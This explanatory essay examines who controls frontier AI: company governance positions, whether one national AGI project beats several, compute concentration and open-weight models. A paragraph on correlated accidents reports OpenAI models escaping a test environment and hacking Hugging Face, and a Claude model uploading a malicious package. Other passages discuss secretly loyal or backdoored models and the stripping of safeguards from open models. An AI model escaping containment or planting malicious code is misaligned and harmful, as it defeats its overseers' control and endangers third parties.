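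Anthropic has also tried to make Claude a check on the company itself. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the instruction in Claude's constitution to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". This could stop a rogue employee who only had access to the finished model, but it would be much less useful against the company's leaders, who can train a different one. Lawfare objects that Anthropic keeps ultimate authority over Claude, and *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that the company writes, interprets and enforces the constitution and could rewrite it at any time. Amodei implicitly concedes much of this by proposing regulation, since he wouldn't need a regulator if the company's own rules were enough.

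### Does Anthropic's argument justify the race?

Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can use Anthropic's founding argument. Altman used a version of it in 2015, when he told Musk it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first. If several companies reason this way, each may join a race that all of them consider dangerous.

thezvi makes this criticism of the January essay. Amodei describes risks to civilisation, then calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", which Mowshowitz reads as a renewed commitment to racing. He also quotes Harlan Stewart, another critic, who noticed that Anthropic had changed the burden of proof. In 2023 it had said that everyone should act as if AI safety might be unsolvable until there was enough evidence that it wasn't. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend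 on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

Amodei replies that restraint by one company would achieve little. In extracts from the essay collected by the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood, he argues that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He believes the commercial race will make safety work increasingly difficult and that only legislation can solve this. He says denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a lead of a few years, some of which they could use to proceed carefully. He also points out that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons already account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models.

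The reply is a reasonable account of what would happen if Anthropic left the race tomorrow. It is less persuasive as a defense of Anthropic's decision to join, because the company's founders helped create the conditions they now describe as inevitable. Anthropic says members of its founding team developed the scaling laws in 2019 and led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Even if others would have reached AGI anyway, an extra competitor can increase the pressure on all of them. The bet succeeds only if Anthropic's influence on its rivals and on the law outweighs that pressure.

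Amodei's position has changed since January. By June he thought the evidence justified binding rules, and by September he wanted developers in democracies to agree to limit the pace of progress. The change addresses part of the criticism, although Anthropic kept developing frontier models while it argued for the limits.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its warnings. Quartz describes the January essay as partly a "positioning statement" by a billionaire who wants society to restrain a technology that his company is racing to build. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June proposals would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Large companies can afford tests that would ruin a small one. However, Anthropic supported exemptions for smaller companies in California's and New York's transparency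 laws, and Amodei has suggested taxing AI companies to pay for a basic income. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but that pledge doesn't limit the company, which would still profit from a reputation as the safe choice.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have said less about who should control AGI, but they have taken positions on open weights. In July 2026 supporters of open-weight models published an open letter, and according to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic was the only mainstream AI company that did not sign. The letter did not commit the companies that signed to publishing their own best models.

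Google DeepMind's public position is close to the argument for an international project. In February 2025 Hassabis called for a "CERN for AGI", together with a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor unsafe projects. That month he also co-wrote a Google blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models but not those of Gemini, its main model. Google gives up little by proposing an international laboratory until governments act on the idea, and in the meantime it can compete using its own chips, data centres and search business. The proposal can still look generous, because such a laboratory could eventually take AGI out of Google's hands.

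Meta makes the most direct case for distributing model weights. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies. In July 2025 he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, but wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In August 2026 凤凰网科技 still listed Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among those who think the United States must embrace open weights or risk losing ground to China. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI, and free models can weaken competitors that sell access. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so control over the company's own decisions is highly concentrated.

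Musk founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the universe". At its launch he argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. This makes safety depend on the AI's character and leaves open who should control it. xAI has published the weights of some older versions of its model Grok but kept newer ones private. Musk warned in 2016 that no one company or person should control AI, but he has had far more control over xAI than he had over OpenAI. He also competes with OpenAI, which gives him a commercial reason to criticise its governance.

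The table compares the companies on the five questions about control. It separates what they propose from what they do where the two differ.

| Company | Who trains the strongest models? | Who holds their weights? | Who may use them? | Who receives the profits? | Who has authority to set rules or stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI and its rivals | OpenAI; it has published two lesser models | Everyone, with broad freedom | Investors and OpenAI's foundation; it wants governments to consider wider sharing | OpenAI now; it proposes democratic decisions and an international body |
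| Anthropic | Careful developers, mainly in democracies | The developer, under strict security | Customers, if the model is safe enough to release | Investors; Amodei suggests redistribution through tax | Anthropic now; Amodei proposes regulators with power to block releases |
| Google DeepMind | Google now; Hassabis proposes an international laboratory | Google; it publishes smaller models | Google's users and customers | Google's shareholders | Google now; Hassabis proposes an international monitor |
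| Meta | Meta and its rivals | Meta decides case by case what to publish | Everyone, in Zuckerberg's plan | Meta's shareholders | Zuckerberg, within the law |
| xAI | xAI and its rivals | xAI; it has published older models | xAI's users and customers | xAI's investors | Musk, within the law |

AI companies are most willing to share the use of their systems, which is also what they sell. Their proposals to share authority would restrict them more, because an outside body could make them delay a profitable model or stop training one. But these proposals mostly depend on governments, so a company can support them for years without giving up any power.

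## Whether one project is safer than several

A government could reduce the number of American AGI developers to one by merging them or by shutting down all but the leader. The research group Forethought considers the effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it describes as a rough research note. It is fairly confident that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies and concentrate power, but not about the size of either effect. It can't tell whether a merger would make the race with China less intense or the theft of model weights less likely.

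### Racing

A single project would have no Western rivals, which should remove the pressure to cut corners described in the race model. Forethought doubts that the gain would be large. Teams inside the project might race one another, and regulators could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They might also build safer products if customers could tell which ones were safer.

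The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can slow down when AI becomes dangerous and still stay ahead, so a merger might reduce racing later if pooling the companies' compute sped up American development. But China might pool its own compute, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan. A merged project would also probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

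Readers who commented on the analysis disagreed about whether a merger would speed up development. One expected it to slow progress massively and thought this was the most important consideration Forethought had missed. Another pointed to nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until funding concentrated on one type of reactor. A third replied that progress in fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics. The Manhattan Project is weak evidence for either side, since hardly anyone in the West was building a bomb before it started.

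### Concentration of power

Merging the AI projects into one would remove the rivals best able to expose a secretly loyal AI and leave the merged project free to keep its strongest systems for itself. Forethought notes that there is only one president, so the merged project would probably be closer to the government than any of several companies could be.

Legislators could try to limit the project's power by confining it to initial training and safety testing and having other companies adapt and sell its models. They could also restrict its right to make money, buy advertisements, invest in media companies and lobby politicians. Forethought thinks these rules would be less robust than real competition. Companies lose customers when they stop offering good products, whereas the rules would constrain the project only if somebody enforced them.

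### Information security

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and better access to government protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it sooner and harder. Some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a large enough project could be easier to penetrate than several small ones. Forethought concludes that a merger would be more likely to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have a stronger motive.

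Forethought expects the US government to be able and willing to secure several projects or make them secure themselves. Some commenters did not believe this. If several developers have similar models, a thief only needs to break into the least secure one, and every additional project adds people who might leak. This is a serious objection because a national security standard would have to work at every company.

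Another commenter objected to comparing the two arrangements at the same date. If a merged project had stronger AI in a given year, it would attract more attacks that year. The commenter thought it fairer to compare projects at the same level of capability, since most of the dangers depend on capability.

### Forethought's verdict

Forethought's best guess is that centralising would probably be harmful, because the added concentration of power would outweigh the benefits. It expects those benefits to be modest because China would respond, and because regulation could prevent much of the harm from racing between companies. It is very uncertain, and says readers should not be very confident that centralising would be good.

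Whether one project is safer depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's analysis puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, at less than 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. A commenter argued that the whole analysis depends on this probability, since it matters little which people hold power if AI takes it from all of them. Someone who thought the risk was 50% might accept a near-dictatorship to reduce it, but they would still need to show that merging projects would reduce racing overall, including with China.

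Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much larger than the difference between one project and several. A government that would manage a single project well would probably also regulate several companies well, so it is misleading to compare a well-run national project with badly regulated companies. If the government is incompetent or abusive, several companies might race without restraint, but at least some of the power would be outside its control.

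Some supporters of a single project say that one is coming anyway because training costs keep rising. Forethought replies that higher costs suggest fewer developers, but not necessarily only one. If training AGI costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two developers could split the market equally and both profit. A leader might still pull far ahead by automating its research. To limit this, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

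Other arrangements fall between a merger and open competition. For example, separate developers could need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Keeping several developers also lets the government merge them later, whereas breaking up a single project that already had AGI could be very hard. But if the government waited until an emergency to plan a merger, the safeguards would probably be weaker.

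### Five developers and one bad leader

One commenter compared each new AGI project to another draw from Bostrom's urn, since a single dangerous AI might be enough for a catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to the people in charge. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of having a leader who is reckless or eager to seize power, adding developers raises the chance that at least one of them has such a leader.

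With one developer, the risk of a bad leader is 5%. With five, the chance that all the leaders are good is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the chance that at least one is bad is 22.6%. The chance that three or more are bad is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

If one bad leader is enough to cause disaster, five developers are about four and a half times as dangerous as one. If disaster takes a majority of bad leaders, five developers are about 43 times safer than one. Five are safer even if disaster takes only two bad leaders, because the chance of at least two among five is 2.3%, compared with a 5% chance that a single developer's leader is bad.

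If there are five developers, any one of them can publish a model that can design a pathogen, and the other four cannot recall the weights. Seizing control of a country is harder if the other four have similar AI and can expose the plot or help the government resist. But a single bad leader might still succeed if the developer they led were far ahead of the others or controlled their supply of chips. The number of bad leaders needed therefore depends on the kind of harm and on how evenly the developers share power.

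A merger could also change the 5%. A government might vet the head of a national project more carefully than a board vets a chief executive, or it might choose someone for loyalty. One commenter gave up drafting an argument about a national project after concluding that President Trump would appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers.

Developers are probably not independent of one another, because they hire from the same pool of researchers, use similar methods, and face the same investors, government and temptation to hurry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. Such pressure could make several otherwise decent leaders reckless at once.

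Recent accidents suggest that technical failures are correlated too. Gangwar (2026) mentions two in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. The companies have different leaders and reputations for caution, but both lost control of a model during testing.

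Suppose there is a 2% chance that a shared cause, such as a government that takes over the whole industry, gives all five developers bad leaders. Each developer's total risk is still 5%, and the rest of that risk is independent.

| | One developer | Five, independent | Five, with a 2% shared cause | Five that always match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one bad leader | 5% | 22.6% | 16.1% | 5% |
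| A majority of bad leaders | 5% | 0.12% | 2.0% | 5% |

The shared cause makes a majority of bad leaders about 17 times more likely than if the leaders' characters were independent, and slightly reduces the chance that at least one leader is bad. If the developers' leaders were always all good or all bad, five developers would be as safe as one. The correlation could also be negative. If careful people leave a reckless developer to start their own, the new developer is safer, but the old one may become less safe.

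### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026 Anthropic provided some evidence of how much a competing developer is willing to slow down. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, so that the model would more reliably do what its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision.

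Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety and security work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay therefore risked disappointing new shareholders.

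Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. The wider effect seems much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

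Lifland stresses that Anthropic is delaying one training run without stopping its research. A single national project that did the same might gain just as little time, so the small gain does not show that one company's restraint is futile while its rivals keep going. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a wait, if it continued as AI took over more of the research, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A short wait before using every new model can evidently delay AI progress more than a longer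 interruption to one training run.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If it fixes a serious security weakness, the benefit could last for years. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and had a different use for its computers. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly.

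Anthropic hopes other companies will adopt its precautions. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices persuaded them to join Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for competition to improve safety, although the evidence is Amodei's own account. He acknowledges that it works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

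Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks the better practices don't make up for the faster race, because he considers even Anthropic's badly inadequate. He also worries that recruits may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about what attracts staff.

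### Two security incidents

On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into the business systems of Anthropic, a frontier developer, in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents entered through sales, personnel and IT software supplied by other companies. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

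Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of systems, but said they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral said it had minimized its access to data.

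The suspected threat at OpenAI was an employee. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a conference-room television on 30 September. OpenAI told the FBI, which arrested an engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged the engineer with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors did not say in the complaint why the engineer wanted the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

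Neither incident is known to have exposed weights, so they don't show that private companies are unable to protect them, but they also don't show that the companies could withstand a determined government. The assurance that no weights were exposed comes from the companies themselves, which might not have noticed a theft. Anthropic's delay is more revealing, because Amodei said the next generation of models required better security than the company had at the time.

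A single merged project could buy less outside software and inspect it more thoroughly than five companies would. But it would still need thousands of employees, and one dishonest engineer might then gain access to all of the country's most advanced work. Good internal security could limit what each employee can reach, as it could in a company.

### Evidence that could change the answer

The case for one project would be stronger if safety rules repeatedly failed to stop companies from cutting corners. In September Amodei warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. The clearest sign would be a developer skipping a test it considered necessary because a rival was about to release a model. If other developers adopted delays like Anthropic's and kept to them despite losing customers, there would be less reason to merge.

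China's behaviour would matter just as much. A merger looks better if China lacks the chips to respond, because the United States could then extend its lead and use the extra time for safety. If China responded with its own emergency project, the merger would have replaced a race between companies with a more hostile one between governments. China's response to smaller steps, such as an American plan to pool part of the companies' compute, may provide some evidence of how it would respond to a merger.

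Governments could test security without waiting for a theft by having expert teams try to steal weights from each company after it had received government help. If one company kept failing, the weakest-link objection would be hard to answer, although closing that company or taking away its most dangerous models might solve the problem without a merger. If all of them held out against attacks as serious as China's, a merger would offer little extra protection.

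A single project would also need safeguards that work against its own leaders. A case in which an independent board stopped an important government AI programme against the president's wishes, and the president complied, would be encouraging. An administration that ignored such a board, or replaced its members until it agreed, would give good reason to keep several developers.

The hardest evidence to obtain concerns the AI itself. If one misaligned or misused system could cause a catastrophe before others could respond, each extra developer would add danger. But if independently built systems could reliably detect and contain a bad one, having several developers would be safer. Researchers can test part of this now by planting a hidden fault in one company's model and asking other companies' models to find it. If they all miss it, having several developers would provide much less protection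 than one would expect from their number.

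## Whether wide use of AI spreads power

Even if several companies build AGI, nearly everyone else will only be able to use it. OpenAI promises a personal AGI for everyone, on the assumption that wide use is enough to spread power. Critics of this promise think most of the power stays with whoever trains the next model. By late 2026 there was evidence for both views. AI had become much cheaper, and about a billion people used it, but a few companies owned a growing share of the computers it runs on.

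### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five AI benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for $0.0004 a question. Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, perhaps because developers can charge a premium for it until competitors catch up.

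The cost of completing a whole task has fallen much less. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices adjusted for quality fell by about 52% a year. Zhu's index covers the wider market, whereas Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models work through a problem at greater length before answering. A customer can therefore buy last year's level of ability for very little, but may pay as much as before to have a current model complete a task.

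How much power cheap AI gives people depends on what they use it for. A good model helps a tenant understand a lease no matter what model the landlord has. If the two go to court, the tenant's chances also depend on whether the landlord's lawyers have a better model or can afford to run it for longer. Cheap AI can also weaken workers, since an employer with the same model may no longer need them. Workers could be better off as consumers and still have less bargaining power.

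Low prices also don't make customers independent of the seller. OpenAI made o3, and it also made the model that matched o3 at a tiny fraction of the price. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks such price cuts are one reason open models threaten the frontier companies less than they appear to.

### How far open-weight models trail

People who want to use an AI model without its developer's continuing permission need its weights. The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 include Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Large 4 from the French company Mistral, and Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December. Amazon published a comparison with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The table gives some of the scores, which are mostly percentages of tasks solved at the first attempt.

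| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 90.8 (Opus 5.5) |
| Public coding test (DeepSWE) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 75.2 (Fable 5.2) |
| Amazon's private coding test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 (Opus 5.5) |
| Scientific research tasks | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 70.2 (Fable 5.2) |
| Amazon's private test of very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 72.6 (Fable 5.2) |

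Open and closed models score almost the same on the professional tasks, and Kimi is slightly ahead on the public coding test. On the very long tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 succeeds more than three times as often as any of the open models. Amazon chose the tests and wants people to use Ergo, but it had no reason to exaggerate how far Ergo trails. The open models are still improving quickly. Ergo scored 20.5% on the very long tasks, almost three times the score of GPT-5.5, a closed model from the previous generation.

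Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the test. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones.

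One likely reason for this difference is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so scores overstate what their models can do elsewhere. When Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. The rebuild also replaced several tests, so secrecy may not explain the whole increase. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* reported that Kimi had matched one closed American model within 93 days but was still 11 to 12 points behind the best. When the best models improve this quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

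These comparisons use only models that the public can buy or download. Developers also have stronger models that they use internally or give to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Tech Jack Solutions notes in its summary of Epoch AI's May estimate that the true lag may therefore exceed four months. Outsiders can't tell by how much, because companies seldom publish results for unreleased models. Such a lead matters most in AI research, where it may reinforce itself.

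### Who has the compute

Few organisations can buy the computing power needed to train and run the strongest models. Large technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure by July 2026 and were expected to add $745 billion in 2026 alone (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of national output in the third quarter of 2026, about double its average from 2009 to 2024.

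Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, but they use a rising share of the world's supply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

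Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and notes that growth at this pace might not last, because annual spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*.

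Even when an AI product has a huge number of users, the people developing it can each have far more computing power than a user does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI used roughly half for research and training and half to serve around a billion users, so each user's share was less than a thousandth of a chip. If, for illustration, 2,000 people directed the research and training half, each would have had more than 400 chips, or 500,000 times a user's share.

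A challenger might not need to match all of this. Kaplan said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which suggests that a good method can make up for a smaller training run. But developers find good methods through experiments, which also need compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A company that publishes its weights saves others the cost of training that model, but doesn't give them the means to find the next improvement.

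### Three positions compared

In a hypothetical case, an accountant subscribes to a frontier developer's AI service, and a payroll firm runs an open-weight model.

| | Accountant | Payroll firm | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can they do? | Use one of the best public models; change supplier | Run and retrain a slightly older or weaker model; keep data in-house | Decide what the next model will do, use it first, and sell or withhold it |
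| What can they lose? | The account, the current price, the version they rely on | Later versions, rented computers, legal permission to use the model | Compute, funding, permission to release a model |
| Who can take it away? | The developer or its government | The model's publisher (later versions only), the data centre's owner, the firm's own government | Owners of data centres, investors, its government |

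The accountant may well have the better AI of the two customers, and can use it without buying any hardware. But the developer can raise the price or replace the model overnight. It could also start preparing tax returns for the public itself, perhaps with a better model than the one it rents out. Switching suppliers helps only if another company offers a comparable model on better terms.

The payroll firm is harder to cut off because it has its own copy of the weights, but it still needs hardware to run them. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Most firms would rent that much hardware, and its owner could end the contract, but the firm could then move its copy to another data centre. Open weights also don't always save money, since Kimi K3 cost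 more to run on a test of office work than Anthropic's closed Opus 4.8.

The payroll firm would not stay competitive if it kept the same model. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a rival that starts a year later could pay about $77 for performance that costs the firm $1,000 today. Cheaper chips would save the firm part of the difference, but it would need a newer model to save the rest. It therefore depends on companies such as Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon continuing to publish new ones.

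The frontier developer also depends on others, but they are few and powerful. Anthropic, for example, rents computers from SpaceX, which trains competing models. A data-centre owner or a government could stop a developer's next training run, but the accountant, the payroll firm and a million customers like them could not unless they acted together.

### Dispersal as a security risk

Many American companies have adopted open-weight models from China, and some members of Congress see this as a danger. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. Their staff had spent seven months examining how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, used Chinese models.

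Much of this use is hard to see from outside. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how far the models have spread. Anysphere built its own-brand model, Composer 2, on one from Moonshot, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

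The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment. The chairmen fear that Chinese developers, with state support, are selling below cost to make the world dependent on them. Some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

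Their other worry is that the models give anyone dangerous abilities. In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen write that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of compute. Epoch AI's tests support the concern about capability. Its researchers used Zhipu's GLM 5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

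These two worries call for different remedies. An American open-weight model, which the chairmen want the government to support, would help reduce dependence on Beijing, but criminals could strip its safeguards as easily as a Chinese one's. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairmen's 12 recommendations, which also include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. Those measures would reduce reliance on China but do little to stop an attacker who has already downloaded the weights.

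### The case that open models protect users

Supporters of open models think these models free users from dependence on a supplier. A company that rents a closed model has to accept its supplier's prices and rules, but a company with its own copy of an open model can keep using it whatever the developer does next. Amazon says its customers value open weights because they feel "in control of their AI". Competition between publishers also reduces dependence. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

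The chairmen's comparison with Huawei therefore overstates how much users of a Chinese model depend on its maker. Network equipment needs spare parts and updates from its maker, but a downloaded model keeps working without them. Running it on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees accept. The chairmen make a stronger point when they say that a model could be harder to remove than a radio mast, because people can copy it, rename it and build it into other products. This also prevents Beijing from taking the model back.

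Having a model's weights does not protect a user from what the developer trained into them. The model could contain a secret loyalty or a hidden security flaw, and the chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss either. An American open model could have the same defects, though American courts and regulators could more easily act against its developer.

The supply of good open models may also depend on the closed developers. Citing federal investigations, the chairmen say that major Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect answers from American frontier models and reproduce some of their abilities. If much of the Chinese models' progress comes from this copying, an American company could slow its followers by keeping its best model private. Open models would then give the public frontier abilities only after a delay, which the frontier companies would partly control.

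Even the chairmen recognise why businesses use the Chinese models. Their investigation also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). *China blows past America on AI* (2026), a July opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, noted that Silicon Valley largely opposed proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models. A ban would make businesses more dependent on the few American companies that sell closed models, and those companies have an obvious commercial interest in the outcome.

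### What would show that power was spreading

Wide use of AI has let more people do skilled work, some of it dangerous, and open weights have made part of that ability very hard to take back. Users have gained little influence over which models companies train, who gets the strongest ones first or who can halt development. Cheap AI may eventually help them gain more, for example by making it easier to start companies or organise politically, but falling prices alone would not show that they had.

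Open models' lag behind closed ones on private tests of long, difficult tasks would be more informative than their lag on public exams. In Amazon's comparison, the best open model trails the best closed one by 52 percentage points on very long tasks. If that gap closed while the closed models kept improving, organisations outside the frontier companies could do much more of the work that now depends on those companies, including AI research.

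Ownership and use of compute need to be measured separately. Ownership would become less concentrated if the five largest owners' share fell below 71%, but that would be little evidence that power had spread if OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of the rest. It would also help to know how each developer divides its compute between its own research and its customers. Independent evaluators with access to unreleased models could report how far ahead of public models they are, without revealing how the unreleased models work.

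A practical measure of a developer's power over its users is how long they would take to change supplier and what they would lose by doing so. Regulators could ask large companies for the kind of estimate that DoorDash gave the House committees. If most could replace their main model within days, a developer would have little power over any one of them. The hardest test is whether newcomers can still reach the frontier. If a university or a small company trained one of the world's best models on computers that its competitors did not own, that would be strong evidence that AI was spreading the power to build models as well as the power to use them.

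## Whether a mission or a legal form can bind a developer

Since users have so little say over which models companies build, much depends on whether the companies keep their promises. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to make their promises hard to break by building them into their legal structures. Such a structure works only if someone has the power to overrule the company's leaders and is willing to use it when that costs a great deal of money.

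### OpenAI's capped-profit arm

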